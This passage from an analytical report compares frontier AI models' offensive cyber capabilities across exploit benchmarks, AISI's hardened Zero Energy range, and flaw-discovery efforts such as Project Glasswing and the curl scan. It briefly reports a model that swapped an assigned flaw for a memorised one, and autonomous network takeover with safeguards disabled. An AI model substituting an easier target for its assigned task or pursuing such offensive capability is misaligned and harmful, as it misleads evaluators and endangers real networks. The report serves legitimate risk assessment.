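| Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 | ExploitGym | 28.4% to 30.4% | 1.1 | Listed as Fable; OpenAI | September 2026 |
| Opus 5 to Mythos 5.1 | ExploitGym | 22.0% to 30.4% | 1.5 | Mythos 5.1 listed as Fable; OpenAI | September 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | ExploitGym, revised version | 30.3% to 42.4% | 1.7 | Token limit, no time limit; OpenAI | September 2026 |
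| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | ExploitBench | 78.5% to 100% | Undefined | Five attempts pooled; OpenAI | September 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | ExploitBench with newer flaws | 5.5% to 39.0% | 11 | 20 flaws from June to August; OpenAI | September 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | SRE-Bench | 55.9% to 88.0% | 5.8 | One attempt; OpenAI | September 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | FrontierCyber | 34 to 86 of 226 | 3.5 | Real systems; Irregular | September 2026 |
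| GPT-5.6 Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber | ExploitGym | 32.1% to 48.5% | 2.0 | OpenAI's own test; Bot Mutiny | November 2026 |

Rows with the same test name are not always comparable. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 ExploitGym tasks (17.5%), while OpenAI reported 25.95% for GPT-5.5. But Cheng and colleagues found that Mythos Preview outperformed every other model when all had the same two-hour limit, so OpenAI's higher figure for GPT-5.5 must come largely from a different setup.

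The test has also changed. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used a revised ExploitGym with 869 tasks, which keeps the model offline and stops it from installing extra software. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on the earlier version, while its successor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, scored 32.1% on the revised one. The successor is unlikely to be worse at writing exploits, so the revised version is probably harder. GPT-5.5 (25.95%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (30.3%) also took different versions, so the improvement between them is probably larger than their scores indicate.

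### Steps within Anthropic's range

In the Mythos 5 system card, as quoted by Epoch AI, Anthropic wrote that the model was "far ahead" of Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development, but "only modestly above" Mythos Preview. On CyScenarioBench, Mythos 5's odds of success were about 2.9 times those of Opus 4.8 but only 1.4 times those of Mythos Preview, which is consistent with that description.

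The next generation step was even smaller on ExploitGym. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for that model, lists the scores under the names Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but they almost certainly belong to the underlying Mythos models. Fable's filters usually pass exploit-writing tasks to Opus 4.8, so the two filtered versions would have nearly identical scores, probably below the 22.0% of the newer Opus 5. If the scores do belong to the Mythos models, Mythos 5.1 scored 2 points higher than Mythos 5, a gain of about 17 tasks out of nearly 900, which chance could explain.

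Opus 5 is one tier below Mythos 5.1 and came out five weeks earlier. It scores about 8 points lower, a gap four times the one between the two Mythos generations. If a company withheld Mythos 5.1 but kept selling Mythos 5, it would hold back very little exploit-writing ability as measured by ExploitGym. Withholding the whole Mythos tier would hold back noticeably more, although Opus 5 still succeeds on more than one task in five.

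Mythos 5.2 then beat Mythos 5.1 on both of the cybersecurity tests in Anthropic's November comparison.

### Steps within OpenAI's range

The size of the step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra depends mostly on the test. On the revised ExploitGym, the odds of success rose by a factor of 1.7 if a score of 100% is possible. If the highest possible score is 65%, as Epoch AI assumed for the original version, the factor is about 2.1. Either way, the step is larger than the one from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1.

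On ExploitBench, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. Months earlier, Mythos Preview had been the only model to achieve arbitrary code execution on more than two of the test's 41 flaws. The two results are not directly comparable because OpenAI pools five attempts per flaw. Since Astra already has the maximum score, the test can no longer measure further progress in this setup.

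Memorization may also explain part of Astra's perfect score. The flaws in ExploitBench are public and may have appeared in models' training data. OpenAI describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead.

OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. Some of the drop from 100% probably reflects memorisation in the original test, but the newer flaws may also be harder, and OpenAI's comparison on them counts only arbitrary code execution, with no credit for earlier stages. Astra still led on the new flaws, which suggests that its advantage isn't due only to memorisation. The size of that advantage is uncertain, because if Sol had reliably exploited one more of the 20 flaws, its score would have nearly doubled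 and the odds ratio would have fallen from 11 to about 5.

SRE-Bench is another check on memorisation, because its 262 tasks come from 19 programs that its makers wrote privately. The model has to work out what a finished program does without seeing its source code, a skill that attackers and malware analysts both need. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and Sol solved 55.9%. With four attempts, they solved 99.2% and 68.7%, so even this new test is close to saturation.

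OpenAI later trained GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised version of Astra, and announced it on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) gives the company's figures. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber had about twice its predecessor's odds of success. On a large collection of Linux flaws, it produced 948 working exploits, while GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 with the same supporting software. This nearly sixfold difference combines the effects of a newer model and specialised training, because the comparison is with the general-purpose Sol rather than GPT-5.6 Cyber.

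The step from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to measure. OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol its most capable released models for cybersecurity and places both at its Critical level (Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). Sol, the everyday tier, thus reached in November the level that OpenAI had first assigned to GPT-6 Astra in September. A network exercise described in the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) doesn't show a clear difference between the two Astras either. GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra finished 11 before an outage stopped the last one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

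### Why working exploits appear suddenly

In ExploitBench, which tested both models on the same flaws, Mythos Preview's average score was 1.8 times GPT-5.5's, but Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on about ten times as many flaws. The second ratio is much larger because code execution requires every stage of an exploit to work.

A moderate improvement in skill can produce a much larger improvement in results when a task has several stages. Suppose an exploit has five stages that must be completed in order. A model that clears each stage 60% of the time will finish about 8% of its exploits, while one that clears each stage 85% of the time will finish about 44%. The average number of stages completed rises only from 1.4 to 3.2, but finished exploits rise almost sixfold. This is only a sketch, because real stages differ in difficulty and success at one may predict success at the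 next.

The leap still matters, because an attacker can do much more with a finished exploit than with one that is four-fifths complete, but it doesn't require a sudden change in how models learn. Stage-by-stage scores can also give some warning of such a leap. Cheng and colleagues report that every model tested on ExploitBench could at least reach or trigger the flaws, and that models from Opus 4.6 onwards had begun to get further. A test that counts only finished exploits would have scored Opus 4.6 near zero and given little hint of what Mythos Preview would do two months later.

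The same reasoning explains why gains after a large jump tend to look modest. Anthropic's models had already learned to finish exploits regularly before Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, so neither could repeat the change from almost never finishing them to often doing so. OpenAI's models seem to have made that change later, at least on unfamiliar flaws. Sol scored 78.5% on the original ExploitBench, but that included credit for partial progress, and it rarely achieved arbitrary code execution on the newer flaws, while Astra often did.

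This also means that a small gap between successive models on today's tests is weak evidence that the next gap will be small. Sol and Astra both scored zero on the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. Scores on those challenges will stay at zero until a model completes a whole chain, even if later models get through more of the stages.

### Do developers pick flattering tests?

Most of the scores in the table come from the companies that sell the models, and those companies decide which tests to publish. Their choices can also make gaps between models look wider unintentionally. When OpenAI retires its CTF set and Anthropic drops CyberGym because the leading models all score well, they remove tests with small gaps. The average published gap would then grow from quarter to quarter even if progress were steady.

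However, scores from outside the companies support the main pattern. CAISI found that Mythos Preview had no visible lead over GPT-5.5 on CTF tasks but a clear lead on ExploitBench, as the developers' own figures also show. Anthropic itself ran the Claude models on ExploitBench, but it gave the transcripts to the benchmark's makers, who verified the results.

For the step from Sol to Astra, the best outside check is Irregular's FrontierCyber, which sets objectives on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. The odds ratio is 3.5, which falls between OpenAI's own results, well above the ratio for ExploitGym and well below the ratio for the newer ExploitBench flaws. FrontierCyber measures finding flaws as well as exploiting them, so it doesn't isolate exploit development. Still, if OpenAI had published only its most flattering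 tests, an outside test should have shown a smaller gap than all of them, but FrontierCyber showed a larger gap than ExploitGym.

Irregular also found that the new model, Astra, performed no better or worse than Sol on evasion tasks. On self-contained exploitation tasks, Sol already scored 85%, so Astra could gain at most 15 points. Irregular did the work with OpenAI, which makes it less independent than a government institute, but it published the flat results alongside the large gains.

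FrontierCyber's difficulty levels are less reliable than its total. Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, yet Sol solved 14% of the easy ones, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. Astra also did better on hard challenges (39%) than on medium ones (30%). The predictions did not fully capture what makes a challenge hard for these models, so a gain on the "hard" level doesn't prove that a model can do more demanding work.

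The objection is stronger when a company compares its model with a rival's. Astra leads every cybersecurity test in OpenAI's launch table, but not every general one. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the model came fourth on a composite intelligence index in the same post. Three of the cybersecurity tests include a Claude score, and for two of those OpenAI lists only Opus 5 and no model from the stronger Mythos tier.

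Opus 5's 12.5% on SRE-Bench also looks odd, because it puts the model 43 points behind Sol, while its 70% on ExploitBench is less than 9 points behind. Opus 5 may simply be poor at analysing programs without their source code, but refusals or an unsuitable setup could produce the same result, and we can't tell which from a single score. Comparisons between two models from one developer are safer, because the company has less reason to handicap its own older model and already knows how to run it well.

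## Do models differ more when they must attack a whole network?

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same on Irregular's short network exercises. But in AISI's hardest simulated company network, Sol failed every attempt and Astra succeeded in every run it could finish. Gaps that wide are rare in tests of single skills. Small differences in reliability add up over a long attack, which partly explains the wider gap.

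AISI began building its own cyber ranges because of shortcomings in CTF tasks. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, criticised these tasks as unrealistic, too simple for advanced AI systems and poor at representing real defenders' monitoring.

### How small differences compound

The compounding that makes working exploits appear suddenly has a larger effect when an attack has more steps. In an idealised attack with 32 independent steps, where one failure ends the attempt, a model that succeeds at each step with probability p finishes with probability p^32. A model that is 95% reliable per step finishes about 19% of its attempts, and one that is 98% reliable finishes about 52%, although they differ by only 3 percentage points on any single step. Measured in odds of success, the gap between them grows from a factor of 2.6 on one step to a factor of 4.6 on the whole attack.

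Real ranges differ from this picture mainly because a model can try again. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time would finish 32 steps in a single pass less than once in a thousand attempts. If it notices its failures and gets up to three tries at each step, it would finish about 77% of the time. Retrying uses tokens and time, and on a defended network it may also alert someone. A model that can retry fails mostly because it runs out of tokens or time, or reaches a step it can't do at all.

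### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's range "The Last Ones" also has 32 steps, spread over about 20 machines. In April 2026, AISI reported that Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished 3 of its 10 attempts, which made it the first model to complete the range.

These averages are close to what the idealised chain predicts. A model with 95% reliability per step would complete about 15 steps before its first failure, and one with 98% about 23. But in such a chain, a model that averages 16 steps should finish about 21% of its attempts, and one that averages 22 about 46%. Both Claude models finished less often than that. With ten attempts each, bad luck could explain either shortfall, but more likely the steps differ in difficulty and a few hard ones stop most attempts.

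The open-weight model GLM-5.2 fits this explanation. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI cautions that a stall like this is hard to interpret, because the model may lack the hacking skill for that step or be unable to sustain a long plan.

GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10. These counts are too small to rank the models, since three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it also counts progress in failed attempts. There was also some warning in the averages, since Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway through the attack before any model could finish it.

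AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", includes operational technology, the computer systems that control industrial equipment. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview could not complete the range, but this was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems, because it got stuck in the office part of the network. The later checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, which AISI recorded as the first completion.

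AISI's two ranges were thus useful for separating the strongest models only until the spring of 2026. Both simulated small, undefended networks in which AISI had planted a route to full control. AISI had warned in April that ranges without defences would soon fail to separate the strongest models.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range called Zero Energy. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two main differences from The Last Ones are that the security controls are stronger and that AISI did not plant a route in. A model therefore has to find a weakness that the designers didn't know about or hadn't intended.

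AISI built the range with the US security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) is the fullest press account. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its internal traffic is encrypted or signed, administrators have a dedicated workstation, and the machines run automatic protection software. The models started without login credentials. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section and gave them no further guidance.

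AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The five months AISI spent building the range, which some coverage contrasted with those five hours, do not indicate how long human attackers would need. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out that this contrast compares the time to build a test with the time to pass it.

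GPT-6.2 Astra came out about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra and was no more successful on this range, but the older model took 2.8 times as long and cost 2.6 times as much. Some of that difference may reflect how quickly OpenAI ran each model and what it charged, rather than greater skill. An attacker would benefit from the faster, cheaper runs either way.

The step from Sol to GPT-6 Astra was different in kind. According to AISI, both Astras did original security research, forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It also concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical". A model can reach that level in two ways, and the relevant one here is to "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only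 a high-level goal. OpenAI had rated Sol one level lower, at "High".

### How realistic was the test?

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards for high-risk cyber requests.

The network's protection software worked automatically, but no security team, human or AI, watched for intruders or responded to alarms. A model that needs 15 or 43 hours would give defenders of a real company's network a long time to notice it. Zero Energy can't show whether either Astra would escape detection or could keep its access once someone tried to remove it.

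AISI also misconfigured the range, which gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. The models still had no credentials, but AISI says they effectively started with a foothold inside the network. The results are therefore good evidence that the Astras can take over a hardened network from within, but much weaker evidence that they can break into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

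Several other features made the range easier than a well-run company network. The software lacked any security updates from September 2026 onwards, the objective was narrow, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation.

Zero Energy has no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in most organisations. Its smaller size could have helped the models, because a smaller network is simpler to explore, or hindered them, because it has fewer weak points. Other conditions probably held the models back. They had no internet access, and AISI considers the results a lower bound and thinks that better supporting software, larger budgets or a human guiding the model could all improve them.

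Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could exploit serious flaws in a range of real systems but could not successfully attack "fully hardened" targets. Both this and AISI's result can be true, despite the apparent conflict, if "hardened" means different things in each. Irregular's hardest targets are real products as their makers ship them, while Zero Energy was a simulated company with older software and one protection missing. AISI's result therefore doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra can defeat every well-secured target.

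All three models came from OpenAI. AISI expects to test other developers' models on the range. Until it does, nobody can say whether Mythos 5.2 would do better than the Astras, or whether Mythos 5 would have succeeded in June, before either Astra was released.

### A jump, or a pass mark that a steady trend crossed?

The Zero Energy results could mean that hacking ability jumped between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released only about two months apart. They could also mean that ability kept rising at its usual pace and passed the level this range requires. When a test has a single pass mark, a small improvement can turn total failure into total success.

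The original research that AISI observed is some evidence of a jump in capability, but the ability may not be new. The earlier ranges had planted routes, and a model that could follow one did not need to do original research, so those ranges may not have revealed the ability.

Irregular's results are better evidence because both of its tests average over many tasks instead of depending on one pass mark. Astra's odds of success were three to four times Sol's, both in the long attack scenarios and on FrontierCyber. OpenAI's progress in hacking seems to have been uneven, since the previous step, from GPT-5.5 to Sol, was much smaller. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe flaws that Sol found, and that each success cost about the same with Sol or slightly more. Irregular concluded that Sol had not reached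 a new threshold.

A rough calculation also suggests that steady progress, even compounded over many steps, doesn't explain the result AISI saw. If Sol made ten attempts, as many as most models had on The Last Ones, then ten straight failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%. In AISI's last published estimate, the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that pace, two months of progress would raise the odds of success on each step by about a third. If Zero Energy were a chain of 32 equal steps, the chance of finishing would rise from 26% to about 36%. A model with a 36% chance of finishing each run would finish all 11 less than once in 10,000 times.

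The calculation fails if some steps are much harder than others. If Sol could do everything except one hard step, a modest gain in the relevant skill would take a model from never finishing to always finishing. Zero Energy's success counts can't rule this out, because they don't show how far Sol got before it failed.

Sol may also have been close to succeeding. AISI says it might have solved the range with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that Astra needed only a third as many tokens as Sol on coding tasks. If hacking is similar, Sol would get through much less of the work than Astra under the same token limit, and a difference in efficiency would show up as a difference in success.

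General tests also show a much smaller step than Zero Energy. Sol and Astra tied on Artificial Analysis's index of overall intelligence. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Sol scored 162 and Astra 166 on Epoch AI's general index. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that 4-point gap equals about three and a half months of progress. Epoch AI later gave Astra 169, which would raise the gap to six months. Both figures exceed the two months that had actually passed, but neither suggests a transformation. These indices cover many fields, so they could easily miss a jump specific to hacking.

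A test by the US defence contractor Booz Allen is a clearer case of a pass mark exaggerating a gap. The company had 18 models try to break into a live network and scored them from network and machine logs rather than from the models' own reports. Only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap piece of additional software then closed the gap. The models that failed therefore can't have been very far behind.

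AISI's forecasts were also wrong. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Ability may have grown faster than expected, or AISI may have overestimated the difficulty of its range, especially since the misconfiguration made it easier than planned. AISI acknowledges that it can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. But the misconfiguration can't explain the gap between Sol and Astra unless Sol faced a different version of the range.

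### An independent check

The best outside check on these ideas is *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests built by researchers at Fudan University in China that anyone can run. In one part, a model must find and exploit flaws in 15 real web applications. The other part has eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total, most of them decoys or dead ends. The model starts with a single entry point and has two hours to take over as many machines as it can. It gets credit for each machine, so a small difference in skill can't become the difference between a zero and a full score.

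The table gives the share of tasks that each model completed without hints:

| Model | Web applications, average of three attempts | Networks, average of three attempts | Networks, at least one success in three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
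| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

The two leading models differed much more on networks than on web applications. GPT-5.5's odds of success were 1.1 times those of Opus 4.7 on web applications and 2.6 times on networks. But the gap narrowed for another pair: Opus 4.7's odds were 1.9 times those of GLM-5.1 on web applications and 1.4 times on networks. Network attacks seem to widen the gap between two models when one is better at the skills that only a network requires, such as deciding which machines are worth attacking and using what it learns from one machine on the next. Liu and colleagues found that the models were generally weak at both of these skills.

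The comparison between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 is imperfect because each model ran with its own developer's supporting software. Opus 4.7 also refused to continue in 12 of the network trials, and the researchers excluded those trials from its score.

Repeated attempts helped less than they would if failures were random. If GPT-5.5 had an independent 31.7% chance of taking over each machine on each attempt, it would have taken over about 68% of them at least once in three attempts. It managed only 43.9%, so some machines were evidently too hard for it every time. The best models took over almost everything on some networks and never got past the entry point on others. These results fit the idea that a few hard steps decide the outcome, and they make the pass-mark reading of Zero Energy more plausible than the equal-step calculation suggests.

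Even so, a pass mark probably doesn't explain the whole gap between Sol and Astra. The Fudan tests predate both models, so they can't measure the gap directly, but Irregular's tests of the two models also average over many tasks and still show a large gain. Most likely, Astra really did improve, with roughly three to four times the odds of success, and Zero Energy's pass mark made this look like a change from always failing to always succeeding.

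In some of the Fudan networks, unlike in Zero Energy, an AI system plays the defender and reacts to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins. The models could adapt when protection software blocked them, but they often set off traps and left warnings in the logs. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the six models, is older than Sol. It is uncertain whether the Astras are better at avoiding detection, but GPT-6 Astra barely improved on Sol in Irregular's evasion tasks, so there is little reason to expect it.

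## Are newer models much better at finding unknown flaws?

The two Astras could take over Zero Energy only by finding a weakness that nobody had planted. In April 2026, Anthropic had described Mythos Preview as a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws in real software. Organisations that used the model found flaws at a very high rate, but they also searched much harder than before. The few tests that hold effort roughly constant show uneven gains from one model to the next.

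### Why discovery is hard to measure

Testers can grade an exploit because they know which flaw it should use and what a successful attack looks like. Nobody has a complete list of the unknown flaws in a program, so when a model reports a new one, a person has to work out whether the flaw is real. Testers can use old, known flaws instead, but models may have memorised them.

In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. It considered the closest substitute to be Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, which combines finding flaws with exploiting them. Mythos 5 caused a crash or worse 80% of the time, Mythos Preview 76.7% and Opus 4.8 61.5%. Mythos Preview's odds were about 2.1 times those of Opus 4.8, and Mythos 5's were 1.2 times those of Mythos Preview. These steps are moderate, similar to those on CyScenarioBench.

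Most of the debate has relied instead on counts of flaws found in real software. A count rises when the model is more skilled, but also when its users search more code, pay for more computing or assign more people to check the results. It also depends on how companies record flaws. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company listed 316 bugs from a single release under three entries in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Another company might have made 316 entries for the same bugs, or none.

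### The surge in spring 2026

Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026, when Mythos Preview came out, and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected these figures to grow because vulnerabilities are often recorded long after they are found.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives larger totals. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, where the model reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.

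Other partners' accounts are less specific. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models did a year's worth of its usual attack testing in under three weeks, but it used OpenAI's models as well as Mythos Preview. All the partners received free credits from Anthropic, so they aren't neutral.

Firefox has the most detailed record. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that work with Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148, and that Firefox 150 fixed 271 found by Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 high severity. In April it fixed 423 security bugs in total, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

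The twelvefold rise from 22 to 271 reflects a change of method as well as of model. Anthropic sent Mozilla the first set of bugs in February, before Mozilla built its own system for searching the code, testing suspected flaws and removing duplicates. Mozilla credits the rise to both this system and better models. A fairer comparison would run Opus 4.6 on the finished system, but the nearest available figures are for April, when about 37 fixes came from the system with models other than Mythos Preview and roughly 308 with it. That is a ratio of about eight to one, but Mozilla had good reason to run the newest model more, which would raise the ratio.

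Mozilla also says it used an early version of Mythos Preview. If this was the checkpoint that scored close to GPT-5.5 on hacking tests, then GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy in April, might have done about as well.

All of these counts may reflect spending as well as the model's ability. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and OpenAI paid for a similar effort called Daybreak. Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. Anthropic's figures give this some support, since business customers used Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations, which would raise the totals even if the model stayed the same.

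One result avoids part of this problem. The security company XBOW had Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 look for flaws in websites, and Mythos Preview did substantially better when both had only the source code. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a writer who used to test companies' defences for a living, treats this result as the best available measure of how well models find flaws. XBOW also says GPT-5.5 is much cheaper and probably the better choice for most uses.

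### One low-severity flaw in curl

The best-known evidence for a small step comes from curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, expected a long list of flaws when he received the results of a Mythos scan on 6 May. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in about 178,000 lines of code. Stenberg (2026) explains in *curl up 2026 summary* that curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug.

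Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl, including fixes for a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw "no evidence" that Mythos found more advanced flaws than those tools had. He added that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find, and that Mythos might do better on other software.

Anthropic had suggested that discovery had less room to improve than exploitation. A month before launching Mythos Preview, it wrote that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them".

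Epoch AI took the curl result as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found. Later discoveries weaken a common defence of Mythos, that curl is so well tested that there was little left to find. By late May the project had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication, a record for one release. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the October release fixed 22 more, including the first of high severity since 2023. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026.

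Some of those flaws may have been in code written after May, and newer models may have found others. But curl clearly still had many flaws when Mythos Preview scanned it, and the scan missed them. This is evidence against the idea that Mythos Preview finds nearly every flaw. It doesn't show how much the two models differ, because nobody knows whether Opus 4.6 would have found fewer flaws, or none, in the same single scan.

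### Recognising a flaw and finding one

AISLE, a company that sells an AI system that finds and fixes vulnerabilities, made the strongest claim for older and smaller models. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, took flaws that Anthropic had showcased in its announcement and showed the relevant code to eight inexpensive models, most of them open-weight. All eight spotted a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. On a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, one small open model recovered the full reasoning and another recovered most of it.

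Fort gave these models the flawed function, often with a hint about what to consider, so they did not have to search for it. He says their results are an upper bound on what they would achieve when scanning a whole codebase, but argues that a well-designed system narrows the search enough for a cheap model to do the rest.

A check that Fort added two days after Anthropic's announcement weakens the result considerably. He gave the models the corrected, safe version of the FreeBSD function. Of the six models he ran three times, only one recognised every time that the function was safe, and three wrongly reported a flaw every time. A report of a flaw from those three carried no information, because they reported one whether or not it was there.

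False alarms matter far more in a whole codebase, where nearly all the code is harmless. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and ten of them have serious flaws. A model that flags all ten, but also flags 15% of the harmless ones, produces about 1,500 false reports, or 150 for every real flaw. It would have a perfect record on AISLE's first test but be almost useless to a defender who had no other way to check its reports.

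Two other companies that sell security products then tested how much the narrowing helps. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the whole file containing each flaw. In 80 attempts across the two flaws, a model named the right function as its main finding only three times. When Semgrep supplied just the FreeBSD function, all three closed models identified the flaw in every attempt.

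Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports much better results with a more thorough workflow that reviewed each file in smaller pieces. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts, after missing it in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw every time, along with one in Botan, a cryptography library. They only partly recovered two others. So a model from February could find some of the showcased flaws when given good supporting software and the right file.

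The remaining difficulty is choosing which file to examine. Vidoc paid up to $30 per file, so scanning 10,000 files could cost up to $300,000. A large company could afford that, but Vidoc did not say how many false reports its workflow would produce across the other files. It counted only whether the models found the target flaws.

Fort replied to such criticism in the comments under the essay on Mythos's capabilities. After curl's developers fixed what Mythos found, AISLE scanned the corrected code and discovered six more vulnerabilities, all of which entered the CVE catalogue. The essayist suggested that months of continuous scanning had given AISLE an advantage. Fort answered that his company had also made a single pass over the corrected version. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* adds that AISLE and Anthropic each had three published vulnerabilities in the same FreeBSD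 release cycle.

AISLE profits if customers believe that the system around a model matters more than the model. Still, curl's developers confirmed the six flaws, so the findings are good evidence that a system without Mythos can find flaws that Mythos missed. They are weak evidence for the original claim about small open models, because AISLE's full system uses a range of models, including some of Anthropic's.

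On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, shipped emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. People could therefore find critical flaws in widely used software without any Mythos model. But this evidence is similarly limited, because GPT-6 Astra had been out since September and the case doesn't show that a model from before Mythos Preview would have been enough.

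### False reports

Epoch AI suspects that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws lies mostly in producing fewer false positives and judging severity better. A plausible reason is that a model that is good at writing exploits can demonstrate that a suspected flaw is real before reporting it to a person.

Without such a check, frontier models raise many false alarms. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on labelling individual functions as vulnerable or harmless. The models wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of the harmless functions. A specialised model from the researchers' own company wrongly flagged 9.7%, which would still mean almost 1,000 false reports in the example above.

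Mozilla had a similar experience. Its early trials with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced too many false reports to be practical, but this changed once models could build and run tests to check the flaws they suspected. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the supporting software, which older models can also use.

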